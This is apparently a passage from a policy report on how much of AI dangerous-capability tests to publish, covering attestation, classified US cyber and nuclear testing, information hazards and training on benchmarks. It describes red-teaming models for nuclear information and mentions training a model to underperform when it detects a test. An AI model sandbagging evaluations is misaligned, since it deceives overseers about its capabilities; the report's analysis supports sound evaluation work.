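Attestation has a different weakness, because an outside tester usually needs the developer's cooperation to see unpublished details or use a version of the model without safeguards. If the tester refuses to sign a favourable statement, the developer may choose someone else next time. Being paid by the developer creates the same pressure, and a government institute may also face it where developers grant access voluntarily.

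An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose developers' unpublished elicitation is adequate in 80% of cases, and an attester approves 95% of those. If the attester also approves 10% of the inadequate cases, its signature raises the probability of adequacy from 80% to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.02), or about 97%. If it approves 60% of them because it fears losing access, the probability rises only to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.12), or about 86%.

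Even strict attesters become less useful if the developer can approach several and publish only a favourable statement. If three attesters each independently approve 10% of inadequate cases, the chance that at least one will approve a given inadequate case is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A reporting standard could prevent this by requiring developers to name the attester before testing begins and to publish any refusal to sign.

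ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, so that readers can judge possible bias and decide whether they need further independent testing. The same rule would suit attesters. A useful statement would also describe what the attester saw, what it asked for and didn't get, how long it had, and whether the developer could edit its conclusions, instead of only stating that the attester reviewed the test and found it appropriate.

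The attester should also choose which material to examine, because a developer making the choice could leave out all the faulty items. If 12 of the 100 yeast items had wrong answers in the scoring guide, an attester who read 20 items at random would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. A legal right of access would strengthen an attester's position, because a developer could not respond to a critical statement by excluding the attester from the next test.

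## The case for keeping the whole test classified

Under the most secretive arrangement, a government writes the test, runs it and classifies all ten layers, including the threshold and the score. A standards body could publish only general testing advice about that test. The United States adopted much of this arrangement for cyber tests in June 2026, and its nuclear specialists have tested AI models in classified settings since 2024.

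### What a cyber threshold gives away

A government's cyber threshold reflects its view of its own defences. If the threshold were the ability to take over a certain kind of company network within a day, a foreign intelligence service would learn that officials worry about that kind of network and expect to cope with slower attacks. The test items could reveal more, because governments keep some software flaws secret for their own use and might include them in a realistic test. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the US policy but accepts that classifying a benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

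A government can't easily hide a threshold while announcing which models have crossed it, because anyone can run a public cyber test on released models. Suppose five models score 40, 55, 62, 70 and 81 on the public test, and the government names the top three as dangerous. If both tests rank the models in the same order, the secret threshold corresponds to a public score between 55 and 62. Each new announcement could narrow that range, so a government that wants to protect its threshold has a reason to keep the verdicts secret too.

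The argument is weaker for biology, because publishing a threshold of 70 on a pathogen test reveals the score at which the tester becomes concerned, but doesn't expose a defence that an attacker could avoid.

### Training for the test

Keeping test items secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to look safer than it is. A developer who has never seen the items can still lower the model's score in two ways. One is to weaken the model's skill across the whole subject, which would make it safer. The other is to train the model to underperform whenever it detects a test, which is cheating that secrecy doesn't prevent.

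A secret threshold also removes the temptation to aim just below it. If developers know that a score of 70 triggers a government review, one whose model scores 72 could put slightly less effort into elicitation and report 69. But developers can infer a secret threshold from feedback. If a developer could adjust a model's skill at will and ask each time whether it had crossed the threshold, each reliable answer would halve the range of possible thresholds, so five answers would narrow a 100-point scale to about 3 points (100/2⁵). Real scores vary by chance, which makes the search harder, and a tester can limit the number of attempts.

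The risk that developers will train models for the test justifies keeping the test items secret, and perhaps the threshold, but not the procedure. A restricted annex could also keep the items secret, though it would carry weaker penalties for leaks than classification would.

### Nuclear knowledge and Restricted Data

US law leaves little choice about keeping parts of a nuclear test classified. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves this category only when the government declassifies it or formally moves it to another category.

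The government reads the Act to mean that Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from public sources. Most other US secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Lawyers call this doctrine for Restricted Data "born secret", and the courts have never settled how far it reaches. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

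Under the Act, if a model produces a plausible detail of a weapon design, a tester without clearance can't find out whether it is right, because an official who marked the answer correct would be confirming a secret. People with clearance therefore have to mark the answers as well as write the scoring guide. The Act doesn't require anyone to hide the formula for a margin of error or the number of attempts allowed, so even a nuclear test could have a public part.

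### Nuclear testing of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its specialists red-teamed the model to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, and that President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies in October 2024 to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

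After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations, and checked it on hundreds of artificial prompts. The NNSA reviewed the results without seeing any user's conversations and confirmed that the labels matched what it expected.

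Outsiders can examine the figures Anthropic published for the classifier. It caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall. All its errors were therefore missed weapons prompts. If s is the share of weapons prompts in the test, then 0.052 × s = 0.038, so s is about 73%. A test of 400 prompts, for example, would have included only about 108 harmless ones. No false alarms among 108 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%, which matters because almost all real conversations are harmless. In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

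Anthropic's account gives no score for Claude from the red teaming itself, so readers can't judge how much information about nuclear weapons the model contained or whether later models contain more. A classified test can still produce something useful for the public only if officials write a version for people without clearance.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies secrecy to cyber tests only, and makes no mention of chemical, biological or nuclear capability. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following:

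| Subject | What section 3 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | A classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities | Which capabilities count |
| Threshold | The level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" | Any public definition of the term |
| Assessments | Sharing with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Who judges what is appropriate, and which researchers qualify |
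| Voluntary framework | Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners | What makes an organisation a trusted partner |

The order also rules out a mandatory licence for new models. It requires the benchmarking process to be classified but doesn't require secrecy for the voluntary framework.

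NIST has only a consulting role. The three lead agencies must consult it, along with several White House officials, on section 3 as a whole. The NSA director decides the threshold and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the defence department. The director does not have to consult NIST, although it was already running tests with AI companies and publishing guidance on testing.

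The wording leaves room for disagreement about the NSA director's powers. "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" follows a sentence about setting the threshold, so on a narrow reading the director sets only the threshold. Hickok reads it to mean that the director also decides whether a particular model has crossed that threshold. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) assumes that the director controls the sharing of assessments as well. All of these readings are plausible, and the framework that might settle the matter is secret.

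### From the order to December 2026

On 9 June, a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The reported reason was concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

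Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement and called its expertise critical, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and pointed to CAISI's public reports on security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

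The halt was only partial, since on 17 July NIST released CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, with a chart of the overall capabilities of leading American and Chinese models. On the chart's scale, a model 400 points stronger than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has about 91%. Publishing a chart of general ability reveals less about what a government fears than publishing a cyber threshold would.

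On 3 August the White House announced that its voluntary AI framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. It also asked which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments on 1 September.

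By mid-September the government had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of the content redacted. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government over the documents. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had still refused to hand over the key ones.

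The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which listed 30 records totalling 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), they were:

| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal advice |
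| Draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but the August report described the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified some or all of it later, or the report may have been wrong. The government also began approving trusted partners about five weeks before it completed the framework for choosing them. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

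On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

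The centre kept publishing on Chinese models and on methods, so AP's report that it had stopped publishing its research is too broad. NIST's list of the centre's work includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, as well as joint work with the UK AI Security Institute and guidance on responding to incidents. The draft on uplift studies followed on 24 November. The halt therefore mainly affects what the public can learn about American models.

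Cairncross lost the post of National Cyber Director later that month, according to *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 November that Clayton would fill the role temporarily while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaited Senate confirmation. So for now, one of the officials the NSA director must consult about the threshold is also the head of US intelligence, which makes a view from outside the intelligence community less likely. The administration had not published the framework by early December.

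### One official who sets and applies the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. On the yeast test, an official could see a model score 72, raise the threshold from 70 to 75 and approve the model. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a change to the threshold was a sensible correction or was meant to favour or penalise a company.

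Hickok objects to the order's lack of outside oversight. It doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or sets vehicle safety rules, it publishes criteria or keeps records that courts and independent experts can eventually review. Hickok adds that developers without clearance may not learn their own model's results, and many people who defend hospitals or power companies won't either. A developer who knows only that a model exceeded a classified threshold can't tell which skill to restrict.

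The secrecy also affects competition. Trusted partners get powerful models early, and the government helps choose those partners without published criteria. Protect Democracy argues that the executive branch is in effect deciding which companies may release products and which customers get them. Its lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

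Supporters can answer that the framework is voluntary and leads only to a review of up to 30 days, so a wrong verdict does less harm than refusing a licence would. But the government has stronger powers outside the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. A company might reasonably treat a voluntary request differently after that.

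The Service also points out that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems creates a target for attackers. Classification keeps the test from the public, but a foreign intelligence service may still try to steal it. If the theft succeeded, that service would have the benchmark, while independent researchers still couldn't check it.

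Another reply is that the public never had a right to the results of earlier tests. The Service notes that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI chose to publish reports, and officials could have ended the practice without changing any law. That weakens the claim that the order took away an established right, but it also shows that public reporting has little protection if it depends on an agency's goodwill.

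Members of Congress with access to classified material can also question the NSA in private. They may find serious misconduct, but they are less likely to notice that a test measures the wrong skill or that its scoring guide contains errors, because finding such flaws takes technical staff and time to study the test items.

### Cleared assessors and other repairs

The Federation of American Scientists would keep the test classified but add an independent check. It proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. They have secure buildings and experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the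 developers whose models they would assess. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use.

These centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which sponsors several of the centres on the Federation's list. An assessor that relies on the department for contracts may hesitate to say the NSA's threshold is wrong, just as a private attester may hesitate to criticise the developer that pays it. One remedy would be to include a centre with a different sponsor, such as one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have suitable staff and a separate budget. Some of them helped with the nuclear classifier.

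Assessors would add more if they reached their own verdict before seeing the NSA's. The government could then publish how often the two agreed without naming a model or revealing the threshold. The figure would need context. If the assessors and the NSA agreed on 18 of 20 models, but 16 of the 20 were nowhere near the threshold, they may have disagreed on half of the four difficult cases.

The Federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on an organisation's function, such as running critical infrastructure. Publishing these criteria is easier to justify than publishing the threshold, because a rule about who may use a new model to defend a power grid reveals little about which attacks the government can detect.

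The framework could be treated the same way. MIL-STD-2169 shows that a secret threat level can coexist with a public procedure, and nothing in section 3 requires secrecy about how a developer submits a model, asks for a second opinion or challenges a verdict. If some of the seven pages are sensitive, the government could publish the rest. It could also report each year how many models it tested and how many crossed the threshold. If the models weren't named, those totals wouldn't let outsiders locate the threshold by running their own public tests.

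Security-cleared American assessors would do little to persuade other countries. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, and they are unlikely to trust an assessor funded by the Pentagon either. They would need their own experts to test the same model, as the UK institute can sometimes do. For most countries, that requires either their own classified test or an unclassified one they are allowed to see.

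## How much a published test helps someone seeking a weapon

The five positions rest partly on different estimates of what an attacker could do with a published test. A restricted annex is hardly worth setting up if a scoring guide adds little to what a search engine already offers, and even an annex may be too risky if the guide adds a great deal. How much a test helps an attacker varies between its layers and between fields. People can also use an automatically scored test to train an AI model, a hazard that was absent from earlier debates about dangerous publications.

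### What each layer gives away

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the form the information takes, and four of those forms matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially promising option, even one that is already public. A template hazard comes from an example to imitate, such as a rival firm's way of organising its work.

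The table applies these forms to the yeast test, as if it covered a dangerous pathogen.

| Layer | Main hazard | What a reader could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Attention, template | The route that experts fear most and the order of its steps |
| Capability measured | Attention | The skill that experts think attackers lack |
| Rules for writing items | Idea, template | The common faults and a way to generate more problems |
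| Items | Attention, some data | Realistic problems without solutions |
| Scoring guide | Data | Solutions that experts have checked |
| Elicitation | Data | Methods for getting more out of a model |
| Human baseline | Attention | The steps at which novices fail |
| Statistics | None | Nothing specific to weapons |
| Threshold | Attention | The level of ability that worries the tester |
| Result | Attention, idea; data if it includes transcripts | Which models can help, and with what |

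Attention hazards are easy to underestimate because they involve no new facts. Suppose a baker's culture could have died from any of 20 equally likely causes, and the baker checks them one at a time. A document that narrows the list to four cuts the average number of checks needed to find the cause from 10.5 to 2.5, even if every cause on it appears in any baking book. Publicity can have the same effect. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes how scientists published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and media coverage then explained its implications. A consensus standard could attract similar attention, with the added authority of experts from many countries.

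The hazard of publishing elicitation methods and results depends on how detailed they are. "Web search and one attempt per item" helps nobody, but a working method for drawing out a dangerous skill might help someone seeking a weapon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing them, could be sensitive to share. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive details from transcripts when the main results don't depend on them.

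The harm a data hazard does depends on what else the attacker lacks. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. Suppose reviving a culture takes four steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of three steps and a 10% chance of completing the other. The chance of completing all four is 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 7%. Instructions that make one of the easy steps certain raise it to 8%, while instructions that raise the hard step to 90% raise it to 66%. A well-designed capability test concentrates on the hard step, so its scoring guide is likely to contain the information that would help an attacker most.

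### Which readers would benefit

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone", where people can apply knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. A scoring guide may therefore give little help to a complete beginner, who may not understand it, or to a state weapons laboratory, which may already know everything in it.

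In this example with invented numbers, publication helps skilled amateurs most. If 5% of beginners could use the guide and none would otherwise have had the answers, publication helps 5% of them. If 60% of skilled amateurs could use the guide and 10% would have found the answers anyway, publication helps 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of them. If every state laboratory could use the guide but 95% already had the answers, publication helps 5% of them.

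AI can increase or reduce how much a scoring guide helps. A chatbot that explains the guide could raise the share of beginners who can use it from 5% to 30%. But the guide adds less if a freely available model already answers most of the items correctly. If that model is right 72% of the time, the guide mainly helps by showing which of its answers are wrong, which is still useful to a beginner who can't tell a good answer from a wrong one that sounds confident. A scoring guide is therefore most hazardous while the best freely available models still fail the test, which is also when the test is most useful for measuring new models.

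A common argument for publishing is that the information is already public. Lewis and colleagues find this convincing when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they would probably rediscover the information themselves. The argument is weaker when there are many unsophisticated attackers, since some of them would fail to make even an easy discovery. Many biological capability tests assume unsophisticated attackers.

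Shevlane and Dafoe recommend setting aside the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same material, and asking instead what decision one would want the whole field to make. A standards body comes close to making that decision for the field, because its standard sets the practice for everyone who follows it.

### When disclosure helps defenders more

The opposing slogans are "there is no security through obscurity", from computer security, and "loose lips sink ships", from the Second World War. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciled them by separating how much a disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders. The resulting four cases can each be illustrated with a part of an AI test:

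| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a hacking technique in every textbook | Open source: the statistics and the decision rule |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: a scoring guide on a pathogen | Information sharing: a newly found software flaw |

Swire also explains that secrecy works best against a first attack and fails if attackers can probe a defence easily and often. Anyone can question a released AI model thousands of times, so its developer can't keep its skill at a certain task secret for long. An experiment with a pathogen is slow, expensive and dangerous to repeat, so keeping the scoring guide secret could delay an attacker for much longer.

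Shevlane and Dafoe assess how much publication helps defenders by asking whether defenders would have known the information anyway, whether a fix exists, how many people would work on one, and how hard it would be to spread. A standards committee could ask the same questions about each layer, though the answers differ by field.

**Biology and chemistry.** Lewis and colleagues note that scientific papers seldom record practical laboratory know-how, and that this may be an important barrier to misuse. A good test question about troubleshooting experiments puts that know-how in writing, so a published scoring guide could remove the barrier even if it contained no new science. Defenders would often gain little in return, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Less is known about chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says chemical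 tests have received less attention than biological ones.

**Nuclear weapons.** Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker, so nuclear engineering knowledge favours attackers. But according to Lewis and colleagues, only a large, state-like organisation could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect information. The main concern is therefore that a few governments will read the test, rather than amateurs. In the United States, the law on Restricted Data already determines much of what can be published.

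**Cyberattacks.** One person can exploit a flaw in a banking program, so publication could help far more attackers. But companies can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the repair over the internet. Many techniques are already public, and Bengio and colleagues note that attackers and defenders can use the same methods to find flaws. However, some flaws have no fix, and some equipment is hard to update. Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with mechanical locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. A test item about an old industrial controller may expose a flaw that is similarly hard to fix.

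Secrecy can also harm defenders. In 2013 researchers announced what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because of the danger, which severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. According to Lewis and colleagues, other laboratories later received samples and found that the toxin was less unusual than the researchers had thought and that existing antitoxins did work. A secret capability test could likewise produce a false alarm about a model, and outsiders would be unable to correct it.

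### Using a test to train a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a scorer rates each attempt, and training software makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers commonly use this method to improve models at mathematics and programming. An automatically scored capability test contains the tasks and the scorer, but an attacker would still need computing power, some expertise and a model whose internal settings they could change.

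Publishing a program that generates and scores test items may be more dangerous than publishing a fixed set of items, even if the program's code contains no worked answers. A model trained on the yeast test's 100 fixed items may simply memorise the answers. Training on a kitchen simulator that generates a new faulty culture each time and checks whether the proposed remedy revives it would teach the model the underlying skill.

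Partial credit makes training easier. Suppose a model completes a hard task once in 200 attempts. In a batch of 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995¹⁶, or about 8%, so a pass-or-fail scorer will usually fail every attempt, and the training software can't tell which attempts were better. A scorer that awards marks for each of ten stages will usually rate some attempts above others.

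*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of biological tasks that AI agents carry out with software tools. The paper recommends objective scoring, preferably by software, and tests that can run quickly in large numbers. Its own benchmark gives partial credit. Testers have good reason to want these features because they make measurement more reliable, but the same features would also make training more efficient.

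Some developers publish tests and training methods together for harmless purposes. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) combines a benchmark of common faults in software tools with a reinforcement-learning recipe and two small models designed to cope with them. However, a scorer that can be used to identify good results can also be used to identify bad ones. Bengio and colleagues recount that researchers took an AI tool for making molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, used it to make them more toxic.

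*CyberDualEval* (2026) is a public benchmark of how well models refuse dangerous cyber requests while still helping with legitimate ones. Its ethics statement says malicious actors could "practice against benchmark environments" but calls misuse unlikely. The release comes with warnings and restrictions on use, which will deter honest researchers more than attackers.

It is uncertain how much training on a published test would improve a model's dangerous skills. Liu and colleagues tested models on their tasks but did not train a model on them, and the warning in *CyberDualEval* describes a possible effect rather than a measured one. A government laboratory or a developer could measure the effect by training a model on half of a test and scoring it on the rest. If the model's score on unseen yeast items rose from 40 to 70, it would have learned a general skill. If it scored 95 on the training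 items and 42 on the unseen ones, it would mostly have memorised answers. The laboratory could publish the gain and keep the trained model private.

Until someone does this, the case for caution rests on who could benefit. Training a model takes more skill than reading a scoring guide, so few attackers could do it. But one capable group could train one and release it to everyone else, including beginners who would never have understood the test.

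The risk also differs between fields. Cyber tests suit training best because software can check the result, but another simple test adds little to the many practice targets already public. A realistic simulation of a company's network is rarer and would add more. Most biological tests need experts or a laboratory to judge the answers, except for design tasks that software can check from start to finish.

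### What experts have published and withheld

In December 2025, the research company Nemesys Insights published a series of papers on building a biological threat benchmark, in which the researchers explain unusually clearly what they held back. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) divides a bacterial attack into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Ten experts helped draw up the tasks. Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask, which the team cut to 1,361.

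The paper includes all the categories and elements, along with some sample tasks and questions. The team restricts the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a step-by-step "blueprint". In Bostrom's terms, the list is mainly a template hazard, because the order may help an attacker more than any single entry.

Grouping the questions by task makes the list hazardous, but it also makes the test better. A model might fail 75% of a benchmark's scattered questions yet answer the 25% that together explain how to complete one task, and an overall score would not show this. The team also removed questions that anyone could easily answer without AI. This made the test better at measuring what AI adds, but the remaining questions now point to gaps in the public sources.

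Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, describe a trial of the finished set of 1,010 prompts on a model that anyone can download. They withhold the model's name because the model seldom refused to answer. The benchmark has no answer key, which lowers the hazard and allows the prompts to refer to real pathogens. But 15 experts had to rate the answers by hand, about 200 to 400 each. The prompts are also less useful for training a model without an automatic scorer, although an attacker could try using another AI model to score the answers.

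Other publishers have drawn the line elsewhere:

| Work | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman and colleagues, framework | Categories, elements, sample tasks and questions | The ordered list of 117 tasks, except to vetted users |
| Ackerman and colleagues, trial | How they ran and rated the test | The model's name |
| Liu and colleagues | Descriptions of three tasks; names and scores of eight models | The prompt for the most sensitive task |
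| *CyberDualEval* | The benchmark and its code | Any trained model |

Liu and colleagues named the models they tested, including ones that rarely refused, while the Nemesys team did not. Liu and colleagues justify publication partly by saying that their tasks cover capabilities already in the public literature. That fits two of the tasks, but they say elsewhere that the sensitive one has no published protocol. Withholding its prompt therefore matters more than their justification suggests.

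The Frontier Model Forum has tried to set a common line for biological tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information into three tiers:

- **Public:** the research question, general methods, who took part, a redacted example item, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- **Trusted networks, such as governments and other developers:** full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and elicitation techniques.
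- **Private, for those who need it to manage the risk:** specific weaknesses in a model, private datasets, and any training data that makes a model better at a biological benchmark.

The last of these shows that developers take the training hazard seriously. The Forum also recommends releasing details of a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Elicitation methods were the most contested item. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted them to be public, but there was not enough agreement. The Forum's compromise is to publish general information, such as the hours spent and whether the model had tools.

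Many of the Forum's disclosure tiers depend on the test results. A developer may name the model if it did badly, but not if the test exposed a serious weakness. Some experts also want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Tying disclosure to results is sensible for a single report, but if a standard did it, readers would learn to treat silence as a sign of danger. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone trying to hide information may infer that it is valuable. A standard could avoid this by fixing in advance what every laboratory withholds, whatever the result.

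The Forum's advice also conflicts on whether to name a model. The Forum recommends identifying models that are already publicly available, so that outside experts can reduce the risk, but advises against publicly naming a model whose weakness could significantly increase biological risks. The downloadable model in the Nemesys trial arguably falls under both recommendations. Withholding its name seems the better choice, since nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

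### What harmless substitutes miss

Another way to reduce the hazard is to test a safe task instead, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. Researchers often have little choice but to use these "benign proxy tasks", according to Bengio and colleagues. The legal risk is greatest for uplift studies, which measure how well AI helps people make a weapon. Running such a study, or even publishing its results, might inadvertently break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Much of the relevant data is also classified, particularly on how states use AI, which adds to the uncertainty about the real risk.

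Publishing a proxy task raises far less concern, but a model may perform better or worse on the real task. The Nemesys team points out that less public information exists on laboratory work with a dangerous, controlled pathogen than with a common bacterium, but more exists on the pathogen's history as a weapon. These differences in training material could affect performance even in a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

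The format of a proxy also matters. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that multiple-choice tests provide a list of possible answers, which real attackers don't get. It also cites studies in which GPT-4 answered 60–75% of the WMDP questions correctly, yet a range of models gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone. At that time, therefore, a good score on a knowledge test didn't translate into practical help. But the finding is old, and Bengio and colleagues report that a later study found substantial help from AI on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon.

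Simulations can also underestimate a model. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of harmless DNA. The model sometimes failed in simulation, but all three real runs succeeded. The researchers think the real runs went better because they returned error messages to the model until its code ran, whereas in simulation the model did not always check its own work. Three successes are weak evidence, since a model with a true success rate of only 37% would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. But they show that a safe, automated test can set harder conditions than a real user would face.

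Even a perfect set of proxies would leave gaps if each covered only one step. Bengio and colleagues note that most tests assess a single tool, while a real project might combine several AI systems. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers faster or gives beginners new abilities. A yeast test with home bakers can't settle that, because it doesn't measure what a trained microbiologist could do with the same model.

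### Whether a published test has ever helped an attacker

There is no well-known case of a published AI capability test helping an attacker. This is somewhat reassuring, but these tests are recent and attackers don't usually reveal their sources. Even if every misuse came to light, 30 published tests with no misuse would be compatible with a true misuse rate of nearly 10% per test. Bengio and colleagues say that attackers use AI in cyber operations, but that available reports rarely show how much difference it made. Tracing an attack to a test that someone used to train or choose a model would be even harder.

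In the closest historical cases, public concern about a weapon reportedly drew others' interest to it, even without technical details. Lewis and colleagues cite accounts that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme, and that Japan, before the Second World War, took the Geneva Protocol's ban on biological weapons as a sign that they were useful. A restricted annex would not prevent this kind of harm, because the public part of a standard would still reveal which capabilities experts fear. The committee could reduce the harm by describing those capabilities broadly and not ranking the threats.

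## How far results can be compared when test details are secret

When a laboratory keeps its test items secret to protect them from attackers, other laboratories can't see them either. If one laboratory reports 62% for its model and another reports 55% for a different model, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were equally hard. Comparison is still possible, because testers can learn a good deal about a hidden test by running known models on it. But these comparisons have wide margins of error, and some disagreements would remain even if the laboratories shared every item.

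### Two secret tests and an anchor model

Suppose laboratory 1 tests model A and laboratory 2 tests model B, each with its own items. The gap between the scores is roughly the sum of four parts:

score gap = difference between the models + difference in test difficulty + difference in elicitation + sampling noise

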